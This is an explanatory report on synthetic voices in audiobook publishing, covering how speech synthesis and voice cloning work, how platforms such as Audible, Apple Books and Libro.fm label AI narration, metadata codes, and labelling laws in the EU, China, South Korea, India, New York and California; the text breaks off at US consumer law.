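# Disclosure and labor rules for synthetic voices in publishing and entertainment

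## What is a synthetic voice, and what are the rules about it for?

A synthetic voice is speech that software produces, rather than a recording of a person saying the words. Telephone menus and digital assistants have used synthetic voices for decades. In the 2020s, publishers, film studios, game developers and advertisers began using them for work that narrators and actors had done, and platforms, unions, legislatures and courts have been writing rules in response. Some of these rules govern what a company must tell listeners, and others govern whether it needs performers' permission to copy their voices and what it must pay them.

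In an audiobook, the voice is nearly the whole product. AI narration means using a synthetic voice to read a book or other long text for publication.

### From text to speech

Text leaves out much of what a speaker has to supply. The sentence "I like apples" can be stressed on any of its three words, and the text doesn't show which. The Edinburgh speech scientist Simon King (2026) divides the work of speech-generation software into three stages in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A front end rewrites the text as a person would say it, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine", and uses the context to work out whether "read" is past or present tense. An acoustic model then predicts, in a compact form, how the words should sound, including their timing and pitch. Finally, a waveform generator turns that prediction into audio.

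In the leading approach, the acoustic model has the same design as the large language models behind chatbots. A chatbot's model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it. The speech version predicts the next audio token, a code for roughly a fiftieth of a second of sound, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the utterance ends. Five seconds of speech can take 250 to 400 tokens. The decoding half of an audio codec, a type of program originally designed to compress sound, then turns the tokens into audio.

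Earlier neural systems gave each sentence roughly an average reading, which flattened the intonation. Current ones draw at random from the many ways a person might plausibly say it. This makes the speech livelier, but it also varies from one run to the next, and the software sometimes stops before the end of the text or adds speech-like noise after it. King also finds that some newer systems handle numbers and abbreviations worse than older ones did, because their designers neglected the front end. Someone still has to check a ten-hour audiobook, and commercial AI narration tools include features for correcting pronunciation and pace.

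Synthetic speech was good enough for wide commercial use long ago, but few people needed a warning that a telephone menu was a machine. King thinks listeners may now mistake synthetic speech for a person, and calls this "a step change".

### From a recording to a replica

A voice replica, or voice clone, is a synthetic voice that sounds like one identifiable person. There are two common ways to make one.

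The quick way to clone a voice is to give the model a short recording along with the text. The model treats the recording as the beginning of a sequence and continues it in the same voice, without any change to the model itself. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) reports cloning a voice from three seconds of audio with a model from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of AI models. The model learned from more than five million hours of speech, begins to speak about a tenth of a second after it receives text, and can keep going for over ten minutes. Anyone may download it under an open licence. ElevenLabs, an American company that sells synthetic voices, says its "instant" service needs at least ten seconds of audio and works best with one or two minutes. The clone is ready straight away.

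A clone made from a few seconds of speech captures the physical character of a voice better than its accent or habits. King points out that VALL-E, a well-known model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, could not reproduce Scottish accents. ElevenLabs acknowledges in *Voice cloning* that a clone made from calm narration may also sound unlike the speaker when the text calls for strong emotion.

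The slower way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one speaker's recordings so that its internal settings fit that voice. ElevenLabs recommends at least 30 minutes of clean audio and accepts up to three hours. Its technical page lists the processing time as minutes, but ElevenLabs' *What is the difference between Instant Voice Cloning and Professional Voice Cloning?* gives the usual time as three to six hours, depending on the queue. The process takes longer at Audible, Amazon's audiobook company. Narrators who want a replica on ACX, its marketplace for hiring narrators, spend about two and a half hours reading supplied scripts and may then wait several weeks, according to ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers*.

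King notes that a business that clones a voice commercially needs the speaker's permission, and a speaker who has agreed can usually record enough for fine-tuning. The three-second figure therefore matters most for cloning without permission.

### Four kinds of synthetic speech

The rules treat synthetic voices differently according to whose voice it is and what that person agreed to.

A stock synthetic voice is a ready-made voice that its maker does not present as any real person. Apple's digital narrators for fiction, "Madison" and "Jackson", are examples. These voices are made from recordings of people, but most products blend many unidentified speakers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI narration*), so a listener has nobody to recognise.

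A licensed voice replica copies the voice of a particular person who has agreed to it. In June 2026 ElevenLabs released a 13-hour audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey* in the voice of the British actor Michael Caine, then 93. Caine had licensed his voice to the company the year before and did not read the poem aloud for the audiobook. He consulted on the production and received payment, according to The Daily Beast's *Oscar Winner’s AI-Generated Voice Used for ‘The Odyssey’*.

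An unlicensed replica can be made with the same technique as a licensed one, but without permission. For example, someone could copy the free sample from an audiobook's sales page, feed it to a cloning model and publish another book in that narrator's voice. ElevenLabs tries to prevent this by checking that the person making the request is present and speaking, but concedes that the check cannot guarantee that the uploaded recording is theirs. Someone running a downloaded model at home does not have to pass any company's check. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that VoxMel, another model that clones from a reference recording, may enable impersonation and "non-consensual voice synthesis".

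The hardest case to classify is a human performance that software has altered. In May 2025, Audible (2025) announced a test of speech-to-speech translation, which would turn an English audiobook into Spanish, French, Italian or German while keeping the original narrator's voice and style. The narrator performed the book, and the pacing and feeling may carry over, but the listener hears words the narrator never spoke. Dubbing films with this kind of software raises the same difficulty, and it also involves the local actor who would otherwise have recorded the part.

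### How an audiobook reaches a listener

An audiobook begins with the rights holder, the author or publisher who controls the book's audio rights. On ACX, the rights holder claims the title and posts a short audition script, and narrators and studios send in readings, according to ACX's *How it works*. The chosen narrator or studio records and uploads the book chapter by chapter, and the rights holder can ask for changes before approving the whole recording. Large publishers often hire narrators and studios themselves. The finished files then go to retailers and libraries, sometimes through a distributor.

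Narrators normally earn a per-finished-hour rate, a fee for each hour of completed audio however long the recording took. Rijo cites an ACX estimate of roughly $200 per finished hour for narration and another $200 for editing and mastering, with about 9,300 words to the hour. At those rates, a 93,000-word novel takes ten finished hours and costs about $4,000, half of it for the narrator. The main alternative is a royalty share, in which the narrator takes no fee and is paid only from sales. An archived guide from 2021 shows ACX offering narrators 50 percent of the royalties under such a deal.

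Software can remove most of the middle steps in this chain. With Amazon's stock voices, a self-published author picks an ebook, chooses among 80 voices, previews the result and has an audiobook "in minutes", according to Amazon KDP's *Learn more about audiobooks with virtual voice*. The process involves no narrator auditions or studio editing. When a publisher makes the recording and someone else distributes it, the publisher knows how it made the voice, but the retailer or library controls the page that the listener sees. A label, meaning a notice that the voice is synthetic, therefore depends on the publisher passing that information to the retailer or library.

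### AI narration comes to market

Google announced automatically narrated audiobooks in December 2020 and pitched them to publishers as a cheap way to test demand before paying a human narrator. Apple Books followed on January 5, 2023, starting with romance and other fiction.

Apple's launch set off a labour dispute almost immediately. Narrators found a clause in their agreement with Findaway Voices, an audiobook distributor, that allowed Apple to train machine-learning models on their recordings. Rijo recounts that SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, met the companies, which agreed in February 2023 to stop using the recordings this way. The narrators objected to losing control of their recordings, whether or not Apple ever made a voice that sounded like one of them.

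Amazon's self-publishing arm, Kindle Direct Publishing, opened its Virtual Voice service to a group of US authors in November 2023. By May 2024 Audible carried more than 40,000 books labeled Virtual Voice, according to The Star's *Audible to start generating AI voice replicas of select audiobook narrators* (2024). In September 2024 Audible invited a small group of narrators to build replicas of their voices through ACX. Under the terms in ACX's *Now in Beta* (2025), narrators choose which books their replica may read, correct its output, and receive a credit that identifies the voice as a replica. In May 2025 Audible extended AI narration to selected publishers, offering more than 100 stock voices and the option to have Audible handle the entire production.

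The market moved from self-published and small-press titles to the catalogues of established houses in about two and a half years. The companies' argument has stayed much the same. Bob Carrigan, Audible's chief executive, told Publishers Weekly (2025) that only two to five percent of books exist in audio. By this argument, AI narration is mostly used for books that nobody would have paid $4,000 to record.

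### Deception and displacement

The rules are meant to prevent two kinds of harm. Listeners may be deceived about who or what is speaking. Performers may suffer displacement, the loss of paid work or bargaining power because a synthetic voice does the job, or may lose control over how others use their voices. People often conflate these harms, and an unlicensed replica passed off as the real person can cause all of them at once. But a remedy for one can fail to address the other. The Caine *Odyssey* illustrates this because ElevenLabs was open about the technology and paid for the voice.

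The first concern is displacement. ElevenLabs plainly announced the narrator as "the official AI voice of Sir Michael Caine", but the audiobook also has 20 other AI-generated voices, along with generated music and sound effects. TheWrap (2026) reports that four producers made it in six weeks. A conventional full-cast recording would have needed actors in a studio. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Name Is Michael Caine* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs pays the performers behind its library voices each time a customer uses their voice. It is unclear whether this comes near what they would have earned by acting the parts, and the label does not affect what they are paid. The companies' gap-filling argument also comes up here, because it is not certain that anyone would have financed a human cast for this production.

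Suppose the words "AI voice" are lost between the producer and the listener, because a shop shortens the credit to "read by Michael Caine" or someone shares a clip without the credit. Caine has still consented and been paid, but the listener now wrongly believes that a 93-year-old actor read Homer aloud for 13 hours, chose where to pause, and perhaps drew on a lifetime's experience when he read the homecoming. Some listeners would not mind, but even they would have paid for, or spent 13 hours on, something other than what they thought it was.

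The rules therefore fall into two groups. Labels and the technical marks that support them address deception, while consent requirements, minimum payments and limits on replacing performers address displacement and control. A company can comply fully with one group and ignore the other. Audiences have reason to complain if it ignores the first, and narrators and actors do if it ignores the second.

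## How do audiobook platforms tell listeners that a narrator is synthetic?

Audible, Apple Books and the independent retailer Libro.fm all disclose AI narration in the narrator field, the line on a book's page that normally names the person reading. Digital audio brings in 99 percent of American audiobook revenue, according to The New Publishing Standard, a trade news site. Most buyers therefore find narrator information on this line rather than on the back of a CD box.

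The accuracy of a synthetic-narrator label depends mainly on who made the voice. Amazon, Apple and Google run their own narration software, so they know which audiobooks use it. A store that sells finished recordings from other companies has to rely on what the publisher tells it.

### Voices that the platform makes

Every book read by one of Amazon's stock voices shows "Narrator: Virtual Voice" in the narrator field, according to Audible's *Listen to titles with virtual voice*. The author doesn't need to declare anything, because Amazon's own software produced the audio. Amazon KDP promises to label these books clearly. Customers can also access them through Amazon Music and Alexa, but KDP doesn't explain how someone who asks an Alexa speaker for a book without looking at a screen would learn what the label says.

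A newcomer has to guess what the product name "Virtual Voice" means, though most people would probably guess correctly. Audible explains on its help page that the narration is computer generated.

Audible uses different wording for the voice replicas that some narrators have made of themselves. The template in ACX's *Voice Replica Production FAQ for rights holders* is "Narrated by Narrator's voice replica", presumably with the real name filled in, as in "Narrated by Jane Smith's voice replica". The listener learns whose voice it is and that Smith didn't read the book. But if a small screen cuts the line off after "Jane Smith", it looks like an ordinary credit for a human reader.

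Apple tells authors that its digitally narrated books appear as "Narrated by Apple Books", which a customer could easily take to mean a production company. A newer label names the voice and identifies it as digital, as in "Narrated by Madison, an Apple Books digital voice". iDownloadBlog's *How to find and listen to Apple Books audiobooks with digital narration* shows this wording on an iPhone and describes the shorter label as the earlier form.

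Apple offers its synthetic voices only for English-language ebooks that are already on sale in its shop and still in copyright. It recommends fiction and romance, and refuses erotica. Authors apply through partner companies such as Draft2Digital, but Apple supplies the voice.

Google calls its equivalent an "auto-narrated audiobook" in its instructions to publishers. By default, its software skips footnotes, tables and the text of figures, although publishers can put them back, according to Google's *Edit an auto-narrated audiobook*. A listener may therefore hear a slightly different text, which a label about the voice alone would not reveal.

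A single narrator credit works badly when listeners can change the voice. Storytel, a Swedish subscription service, has a "voice switcher" that lets listeners change narrators in the middle of a book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Audible Expands Catalog with AI Narration and Translation Services* (2025). If the original narrator is human and the alternative is synthetic, a credit on the book's page will be wrong while the synthetic voice is playing. An accurate notice would have to appear in the player and change with the voice.

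### Recordings that arrive from outside

Audible has mostly avoided relying on publishers' declarations by refusing AI recordings made with other companies' tools. ACX requires a human reader "unless otherwise authorized" and tells rights holders not to pay producers they suspect of using text-to-speech without permission. Its audio requirements specify no further penalty and leave much of the detection to rights holders, who may not be trained to recognise synthetic speech.

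ACX also requires each recording to open with spoken credits for the title, author and narrator, which must match the shop page and cover. So someone who passes off software as a human narrator has to put the false credit in the audio as well as in the text.

Selected publishers can use Audible's own AI narration tools, but TechCentral reported in 2025 that the company generally did not accept recordings that publishers had made with third-party AI voices. Exclusion can mean losing many sales, because The New Publishing Standard puts Audible's share of the US market at roughly 63 percent. Publishers therefore have an incentive to hide their use of an outside voice, and if they succeed, listeners see no AI label.

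The policy may soon change. ACX now tells producers that Audible "is working to accept third-party TTS content" (text-to-speech recordings), but gives no date. Audible would then need publishers to declare how they made their recordings, as other shops already require.

Other audiobook shops are more open to AI narration, according to an early 2026 summary of their policies by The New Publishing Standard, which strongly favours the technology. Google Play Books and Kobo Writing Life, Kobo's self-publishing service, accept it. Spotify accepts it with written disclosure, and Apple Books and Storytel also require disclosure. The summary doesn't give the wording that customers see, and a publisher's declaration on an upload form reaches listeners only if the shop displays it.

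Libro.fm, which sells audiobooks in partnership with independent bookshops, is more candid than its larger competitors about its reliance on publishers for disclosure. It says it cannot know whether a book has AI narration unless the publisher indicates it. When it does find out, it places an AI tag under "narrator" on the product page, and clicking the tag brings up an explanation. The company has promised never to knowingly promote AI-narrated books, but it has not promised to exclude them from its catalogue.

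| Platform | Accepts AI narration? | Who supplies the information? | Label or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audible and Amazon: Virtual Voice | Yes, for authors in the beta | Amazon | "Narrator: Virtual Voice" |
| Audible: voice replicas | Yes, in a limited beta | ACX and the narrator | "Narrated by Narrator's voice replica" |
| Audible: ordinary ACX uploads | No, unless authorised | Producer and rights holder | Ordinary narrator credit |
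| Apple Books: Apple's own voices | Yes, for eligible ebooks | Apple | The voice's name, then "an Apple Books digital voice" |
| Apple Books: other AI recordings | Yes | Publisher | Disclosure required |
| Google Play Books | Yes | Google, for its own voices | Google's term is "auto-narrated" |
| Kobo Writing Life | Yes, reportedly without restriction | Publisher | No disclosure rule reported |
| Spotify | Yes | Publisher | Written disclosure required |
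| Storytel | Yes | Publisher | Disclosure required |
| Libro.fm | Yes, but will not knowingly promote it | Publisher, or a customer who reports it | AI tag under "narrator" |

### From the publisher's data feed to the shop page

Most large publishers send shops a book's details in a data file that uses ONIX, an international format that the trade standards body EDItEUR maintains. An ONIX record contains the title, price, publication date and contributors, with standard codes for anything that computers must interpret the same way everywhere.

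An audiobook's ONIX record lists each contributor with a role, and the code E07 means "read by". A human reader's name normally follows. For a stock synthetic voice, the publisher can instead use a code from the standard's list of unnamed persons: 05 for a synthesised male voice, 06 for a female one and 07 for an unspecified one. Code 08 means a synthesised voice based on a real voice actor, which suits a voice replica.

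The file then goes to a retailer, often through a distributor that handles many publishers. The retailer's software copies the details from the file into its database and builds the shop page from them. To produce a label, the software has to recognise the code and turn it into words such as "synthesised voice".

The information can disappear at any of these steps:

- The publisher may enter the voice's brand name as if it belonged to a person. "Read by Madison" is a perfectly valid record, and nobody further along would have reason to question it.
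- The distributor may convert the record into a simpler format, such as a spreadsheet with one column for the narrator's name and nowhere to put the code.
- The retailer's software may ignore a code that it doesn't recognise and leave the narrator line blank.
- The product page may be correct while a search result, a recommendation email or a car's display shows only the cover, title and author.

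The first failure does the most damage because it can lead to a false credit even when every later step works properly. With the other three, there may still be a correct original record to compare with the shop page. ONIX can carry a publisher's declaration but cannot verify it.

Some productions are also hard to describe with these codes. Code 08 fits a book read entirely by a replica, but it fits less well when software has translated a narrator's own performance into another language.

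Many public libraries lend digital books through Libby, an app owned by OverDrive, the distributor that licenses the books to them. Publishers supply the books' details to OverDrive, librarians choose from its catalogue, and borrowers see the selections in the app. A library that wants to avoid AI narration therefore needs to know whether a book's narrator is synthetic when it buys the licence. Borrowers can tag books in Libby, but these tags are personal lists, not disclosures from publishers.

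Anyone who unknowingly buys an AI-narrated book from Libro.fm can email the company for a refund or the return of a credit, and anyone can report a book that seems to lack a tag. Libro.fm therefore relies partly on listeners to catch undisclosed AI narration. Refunds help only listeners who notice something odd or read about the book afterwards. Libro.fm's statement sets no penalty for publishers that fail to declare a synthetic voice.

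### Avoiding synthetic narrators

A label on a book's page lets customers decide whether to buy that book, but filtering AI narration out of search results is harder. Audible tells customers how to find its synthetic narrators by searching for "virtual voice", but its instructions don't include a way to hide them.

Some customers have built their own filters. A browser extension on Mozilla's site removes Virtual Voice books from Audible's listings, and its developer complains of seeing "pages and pages" of them. In October, Foliovision (2025), a software company's blog, described how to exclude narrators with "virtual" in their name by adding an instruction to a search page's address. It also reported that a third-party script meant to add a checkbox to Audible's site had stopped working.

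These filters work only because Amazon uses the same words each time, which also makes them fragile. A search that excludes "virtual" would presumably still show a book credited to "Jane Smith's voice replica", and a small change to Audible's website can break a script. Few customers will edit a web address to choose an audiobook, and phone app users may not have an address to edit.

The platform could easily add an official filter if it stored the type of voice separately from the narrator's name. Customers could then exclude stock voices but keep replicas, for example, or search specifically for AI narration. ACX says Audible is improving how customers find books as its catalogue grows, but doesn't mention such a filter.

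### The Argon series

On November 10, 2026, the German audiobook publisher Argon began releasing a series called *longstoryshort – Klassiker in 30 Minuten* ("classics in 30 minutes"). The series started with works by Heinrich Mann, Marie von Ebner-Eschenbach and Arthur Schnitzler. Argon used AI to condense the texts and synthetic voices from ElevenLabs to read them.

The publisher Argon identifies each audiobook in its longstoryshort experiment as an AI production on the cover, in the product text and in the spoken introduction, according to BuchMarkt's *argon startet KI-Experiment longstoryshort um Klassiker der Backlist zu bewerben* (2026). Argon also told the magazine that it used only licensed voices and that its editors checked and revised every text.

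Putting the notice in the product text, on the cover and in the audio protects against different failures. If a shop drops the line from the product text, the notice is still on the cover, provided the customer can read it at thumbnail size. The spoken notice is part of the audio file, so it does not depend on the shop's database, but a buyer may not hear it until after paying. On Apple Books, however, the sample is automatically the first five minutes of the book, according to ACX, so a notice in the spoken introduction could reach someone who is still deciding.

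A week after the launch, Entangled Text's *Audible adds AI-voiced audiobook overviews as Recaps and Ask a Question widen* (2026) reported in its summary that Argon "faces boycott". Entangled Text sells AI writing software and publishes industry news. It is unclear from the summary who objected, why, how many people were involved or what they wanted Argon to change.

The series carries three notices, so listeners are unlikely to complain of secrecy. They might object to a machine abridging Heinrich Mann, to a machine reading the abridged text, or to both, and the phrase "AI production" does not distinguish between these uses. They might also object that the publisher spent money on software instead of an actor, and a clearer label would not settle any of these objections.

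German narrators had already made a broader case against synthetic voices. In *Sprechen erzeugt ein Glücksgefühl*, Anna-Sophia Lumpe, who chairs the German narrators' association, argues that technology companies are offering to solve a "problem" with narrators that does not exist, and that they judge the work by their own unsuitable standards. The essay concerns the profession in general and does not show who called for the boycott.

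Argon defends the short versions by saying they will lead people to its full-length human recordings. Each short version costs €0.99 and refers buyers to the complete audiobook. Managing director Frederik Wehmeier told BuchMarkt that the series was an experiment and that, if it succeeded, Argon might extend it to editions in simple language. Publisher Heike Schmidtke said that AI could not match the depth of human interpretation and, in her understanding of the technology, never would.

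This argument differs from the claim that AI makes audiobooks that would otherwise be too expensive to record. At ACX's estimated rates, narrating and editing a half-hour reading would cost only about $200, although a German publisher's costs may well be higher. Argon may be right that the series will bring listeners to its human narrators, but it would need sales figures for the full recordings to show this.

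### AI voices around the book

A human-narrated audiobook can now come with synthetic speech that the narrator field does not describe. On November 16, 2026, Audible introduced "audio discovery", short spoken overviews that recommend books to American customers. The overviews combine samples, information about a book's themes and, where available, comments from the author or Audible's editors. Rao (2026) reports in *Audible’s audio discovery tool uses short sound bites to recommend audiobooks* that the overviews mix past author recordings with narration by Virtual Voice.

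This mixture makes disclosure harder than for a whole book, because a listener may hear the author's real voice, then a synthetic presenter, then a sample of the human narrator in one clip. Customers can also have an overview play when their current book ends, perhaps while they are driving or washing up. A written notice would be easy to miss then, but a short spoken one at the start would work.

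Audible has publicly disclosed its use of the technology. Albanese (2026), in *Audible Harnesses AI to Expand Features for Listeners*, likewise reports that Audible's AI speech software narrates the overviews, with text drawn from synopses, reviews and other public material. Neither Albanese nor Rao describes a label inside the app, so a customer who has not read the announcement may not be able to tell which voice in the clip is synthetic.

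Audible is also expanding two features for people who already have access to a book. Recaps summarizes the story in audio up to the point where the listener stopped, and Ask a Question answers questions about characters, plot or historical references. Both began with small selections of books earlier in 2026, and Audible planned a wider American release in December. Audible's help page *Ask a question while you listen* tells customers that AI generates the answers, but many people will never open it.

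Authors and publishers have some control over these additions. ACX lets creators withdraw their titles from Recaps and Ask a Question, according to Entangled Text, but Audible has named no opt-out for the discovery overviews, possibly because they draw on public descriptions and Audible's existing interviews, whereas a recap summarises the book itself. An author might still object to hearing an old interview cut together with a synthetic presenter.

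Spotify has a similar recap feature and gives authors who publish through its own service more control over it. They can turn recaps off for one book or all of them, and the change may take up to 72 hours, according to Spotify's *Audiobooks recaps*. Authors who publish another way have to ask their publisher. The setting is in the author's account, so a narrator who doesn't want an AI summary attached to a performance has to persuade the author or publisher to turn recaps off.

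## What does the law require listeners to be told?

The labels on Audible, Apple Books and Libro.fm began as company policy. Between September 2025 and August 2026, labelling laws took effect in China, South Korea, India, New York, California and the European Union. These laws differ most on stock voices, which don't belong to anyone a listener could recognise. China's rules cover any synthetic human voice. The EU requires a public notice only for deepfakes, and New York's advertising law exempts audio-only advertisements.

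### Who must act under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives separate duties to the company that supplies an AI system (the "provider") and the company that uses it professionally (the "deployer"). For example, ElevenLabs supplies the voices for Argon's half-hour German classics, so it is the provider and Argon is the deployer.

Self-published authors can be deployers too. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats a person as a professional user if they regularly earn money from the activity. An author in Ohio who sells a Virtual Voice audiobook in Germany would probably be covered, because the law also applies to deployers outside the EU who intend people there to hear the result.

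A shop that only sells other companies' recordings controls the product page but has no duty under Article 50 to label the recordings, because it is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest that deployers address this in their contracts with distributors. A publisher could make a visible AI label a condition of sale, but a small publisher may struggle to get Amazon to agree.

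### Marking the file

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty covers both stock voices and replicas, and it still applies when a system is released under an open licence.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how to comply. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a simpler way to show regulators that they are obeying the law. About 190 organisations had signed by July 31, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

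Signatories mark audio with digitally signed metadata, which reveals tampering, and with an inaudible watermark in the sound itself, which is harder to remove. They must also offer a tool, generally free of charge, that reads these marks.

Listeners learn nothing from a hidden mark until somebody checks for it, so a deployer that has to inform the public cannot rely on the provider's mark and must add a notice that people can see or hear.

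Routine AI editing, such as removing background noise or evening out the volume of a human recording, does not require a mark. The Commission also exempts custom voices that let people with disabilities speak their own words. Its guidelines treat machine translation of text as a minor change, but they require a mark for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. So if Audible translates an English audiobook into French and keeps the narrator's voice, the French audio needs a mark even if the French script does not.

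### When is a synthetic voice a deepfake?

Deployers must tell the public when audio is a deepfake. The Act defines this as AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

A stock voice seems to fall outside this definition, which comes from a law written to stop people from faking a politician's speech. Apple's "Madison" is not an existing person, and a voice blended from many speakers may not resemble any of them.

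The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Under its guidelines, a deepfake may resemble someone who "can plausibly exist", and realistic AI personas count as persons. Under this reading, Madison resembles a woman who could exist, so the outcome depends on whether listeners would wrongly believe the recording is authentic. The guidelines define authenticity partly by how something was made, including whether real people took part.

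In one of its examples, however, the Commission says that replicating voices for fictional characters in audiobooks, games or animation does not create a deepfake "when there is no deception as to the identity of the narrators". The example does not mention a stock voice that reads an entire book, but the same reasoning would seem to apply.

The wording of a credit can therefore decide whether the law requires a label. If a shop credits "Madison, an Apple Books digital voice", nobody should be deceived and the recording is probably not a deepfake, so publishers who label honestly have little to fear from this rule. If the shop writes "Read by Madison", some customers will think a woman recorded it, and the same recording may count as a deepfake.

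A blank narrator line is harder to judge. The publisher has made no false statement, but many listeners will assume that a person is reading. Under the guidelines, disclosure can be required even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. Deployers should also consider everyone likely to hear the recording, including children and elderly people, rather than an average listener. Leaving the line blank would therefore be riskier for a picture book than for a thriller.

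The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. If the court reads "existing persons" literally, a stock voice will need only the hidden mark, not a label.

### The lighter rule for artistic works

Deployers still have to disclose a deepfake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This rule, often called the artistic exception, mainly changes where the notice goes.

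The Commission interprets the category strictly. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor qualifies for the lighter treatment, but a work that is both creative and informative falls under the ordinary rule. A novel read by a replica of an actor's voice should therefore get the lighter treatment, while a celebrity's memoir read by a replica of the celebrity's voice might not.

Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists opening credits, accompanying notes and the packaging of a physical copy among the acceptable places for the notice. On a digital service, the notice can appear in the interface if users don't have to search for it. End credits alone are not enough, because people must receive the information by the time they first encounter the deepfake. An audiobook publisher would therefore have to disclose that the narrator is software by the time the narration begins.

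### What an audible notice sounds like

The code calls for a short, plain-language spoken disclaimer at the start of deepfake audio outside the artistic category. The disclaimer can be in English or the language of the recording. Long recordings should have reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. If the listener has a screen, as in a car or on a phone, the deployer should also provide a visual label.

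A company may use a recognisable sound instead of spoken words if it teaches the public what the sound means. The code also asks for accessible alternatives, such as a vibration before playback for people with hearing impairments. A task force is to develop a common EU sound.

Media companies objected to repeated notices while the guidelines were in draft. The industry's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) argued that Article 50 sets only the latest moment for disclosure and creates no continuing duty. It called repetition in audio "particularly impractical" and warned that repeated notices could disrupt listening. The final guidelines still recommend later notices when people are likely to miss the beginning, but only "where possible".

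The companies have a reasonable point about audiobooks, because people usually start them at the beginning. A single opening notice works much less well on radio, where listeners tune in halfway through, and on social media, where users share clips without the opening.

The code's visual label must have the capital letters "AI" as its main element, unless national language law requires a translation. A signatory that needed to label a deepfake could not rely on "Virtual Voice" or "digital voice" alone, because neither phrase includes "AI" or "artificial intelligence".

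### EU dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until December 2 to start marking the output of systems already on the market. It did not delay the deployer's duty to disclose deepfakes.

Article 50 does not require publishers to label deepfake audio generated before August 2, 2026. Michael Caine's *Odyssey* therefore needs no notice under Article 50, because ElevenLabs released it in June. A publisher could apparently generate a recording in July 2026 and release it in 2027 without having to label it under this rule.

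National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them. They can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A publisher with an annual turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €30,000.

### China labels the voice whether or not it deceives

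China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on September 1, 2025. They require labels for several types of AI service, including those that synthesise human voices or imitate a particular person's voice. A stock voice therefore needs a label even if it doesn't imitate a particular person.

The company offering the voice tool must add a notice that people can perceive. This can be a spoken statement or a distinctive rhythm at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the audio, or a prominent notice in the interface around it. An accompanying national standard specifies the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", though few listeners are likely to recognise it without an explanation.

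The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. Platforms that distribute content must check uploads for this information. They label a file as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds other signs. EU law places no comparable duty on ordinary audiobook shops.

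China's labelling measures contain no exception for art or fiction, but a user can ask the voice tool for a file without the perceptible label. The company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the file, and it must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who then publishes the file online has to declare that it is synthetic. The measures leave penalties to existing law.

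### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that provide generative AI products must tell users in advance that they are using AI and must identify the output as AI-generated. The Act is stricter about sound, images and video that people could easily mistake for reality, and requires a notice that users can clearly recognise. As in the EU, a company can present this notice so that it does not interfere with the enjoyment of an artistic work.

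The Act's stricter rule can cover a realistic stock voice even if it does not resemble an existing person. But the duty applies to businesses that provide AI or AI-based services. Under government guidance, a film company that only uses an AI tool to make a film counts as a user and has no duty to label it. An audiobook publisher that buys narration from a voice company could probably argue that it is a user too. Failing to give the advance notice can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), although the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

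India's amendments to its rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. They cover synthetic audio and video that depict a person or event and that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. A service that generates such audio must put a prominent spoken disclosure before it and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and check the answers.

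The draft rules would have required an audio label during the first 10 percent of a recording, which is the first hour of a ten-hour audiobook. The government dropped this requirement from the final rules.

India exempts good-faith editing and some uses for translation and accessibility, but has no general exception for fiction. An intermediary that breaks the rules risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post, rather than paying a fixed fine.

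### New York and California

New York's law on synthetic performers took effect on June 9, 2026. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously in the advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

New York's statute defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that gives the impression of a human performance but that nobody would recognise as an identifiable performer. It therefore covers invented people but not replicas of real performers, which other laws address. Read literally, the EU's deepfake rule does almost the reverse.

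However, the law does not apply to audio advertisements, so a company can use a stock voice on the radio without a notice, though it must disclose an invented spokeswoman in a video. The law also exempts AI used only to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work.

It is unclear whether the definition covers a stock voice that speaks over pictures in a television commercial. The commercial is not audio-only, but the definition requires the impression of a visual or audiovisual performance, which an unseen narrator may not give.

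California's AI Transparency Act regulates companies that make image, video or audio generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The companies must embed a hidden disclosure in their output, offer a free detection tool and give users the option of adding a visible or audible label. Because users can decline to add the label, the Act does not guarantee that a listener will be told anything.

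Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation. The Act exempts products that provide only professionally made games, television, films, streaming or interactive experiences. From January 2027, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines must also show users any origin information they find in files. That list does not include ordinary audiobook shops.

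### Older consumer law and the federal challenge

The United States has no general federal law requiring labels on synthetic voices. But the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses. Under the Commission's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision.

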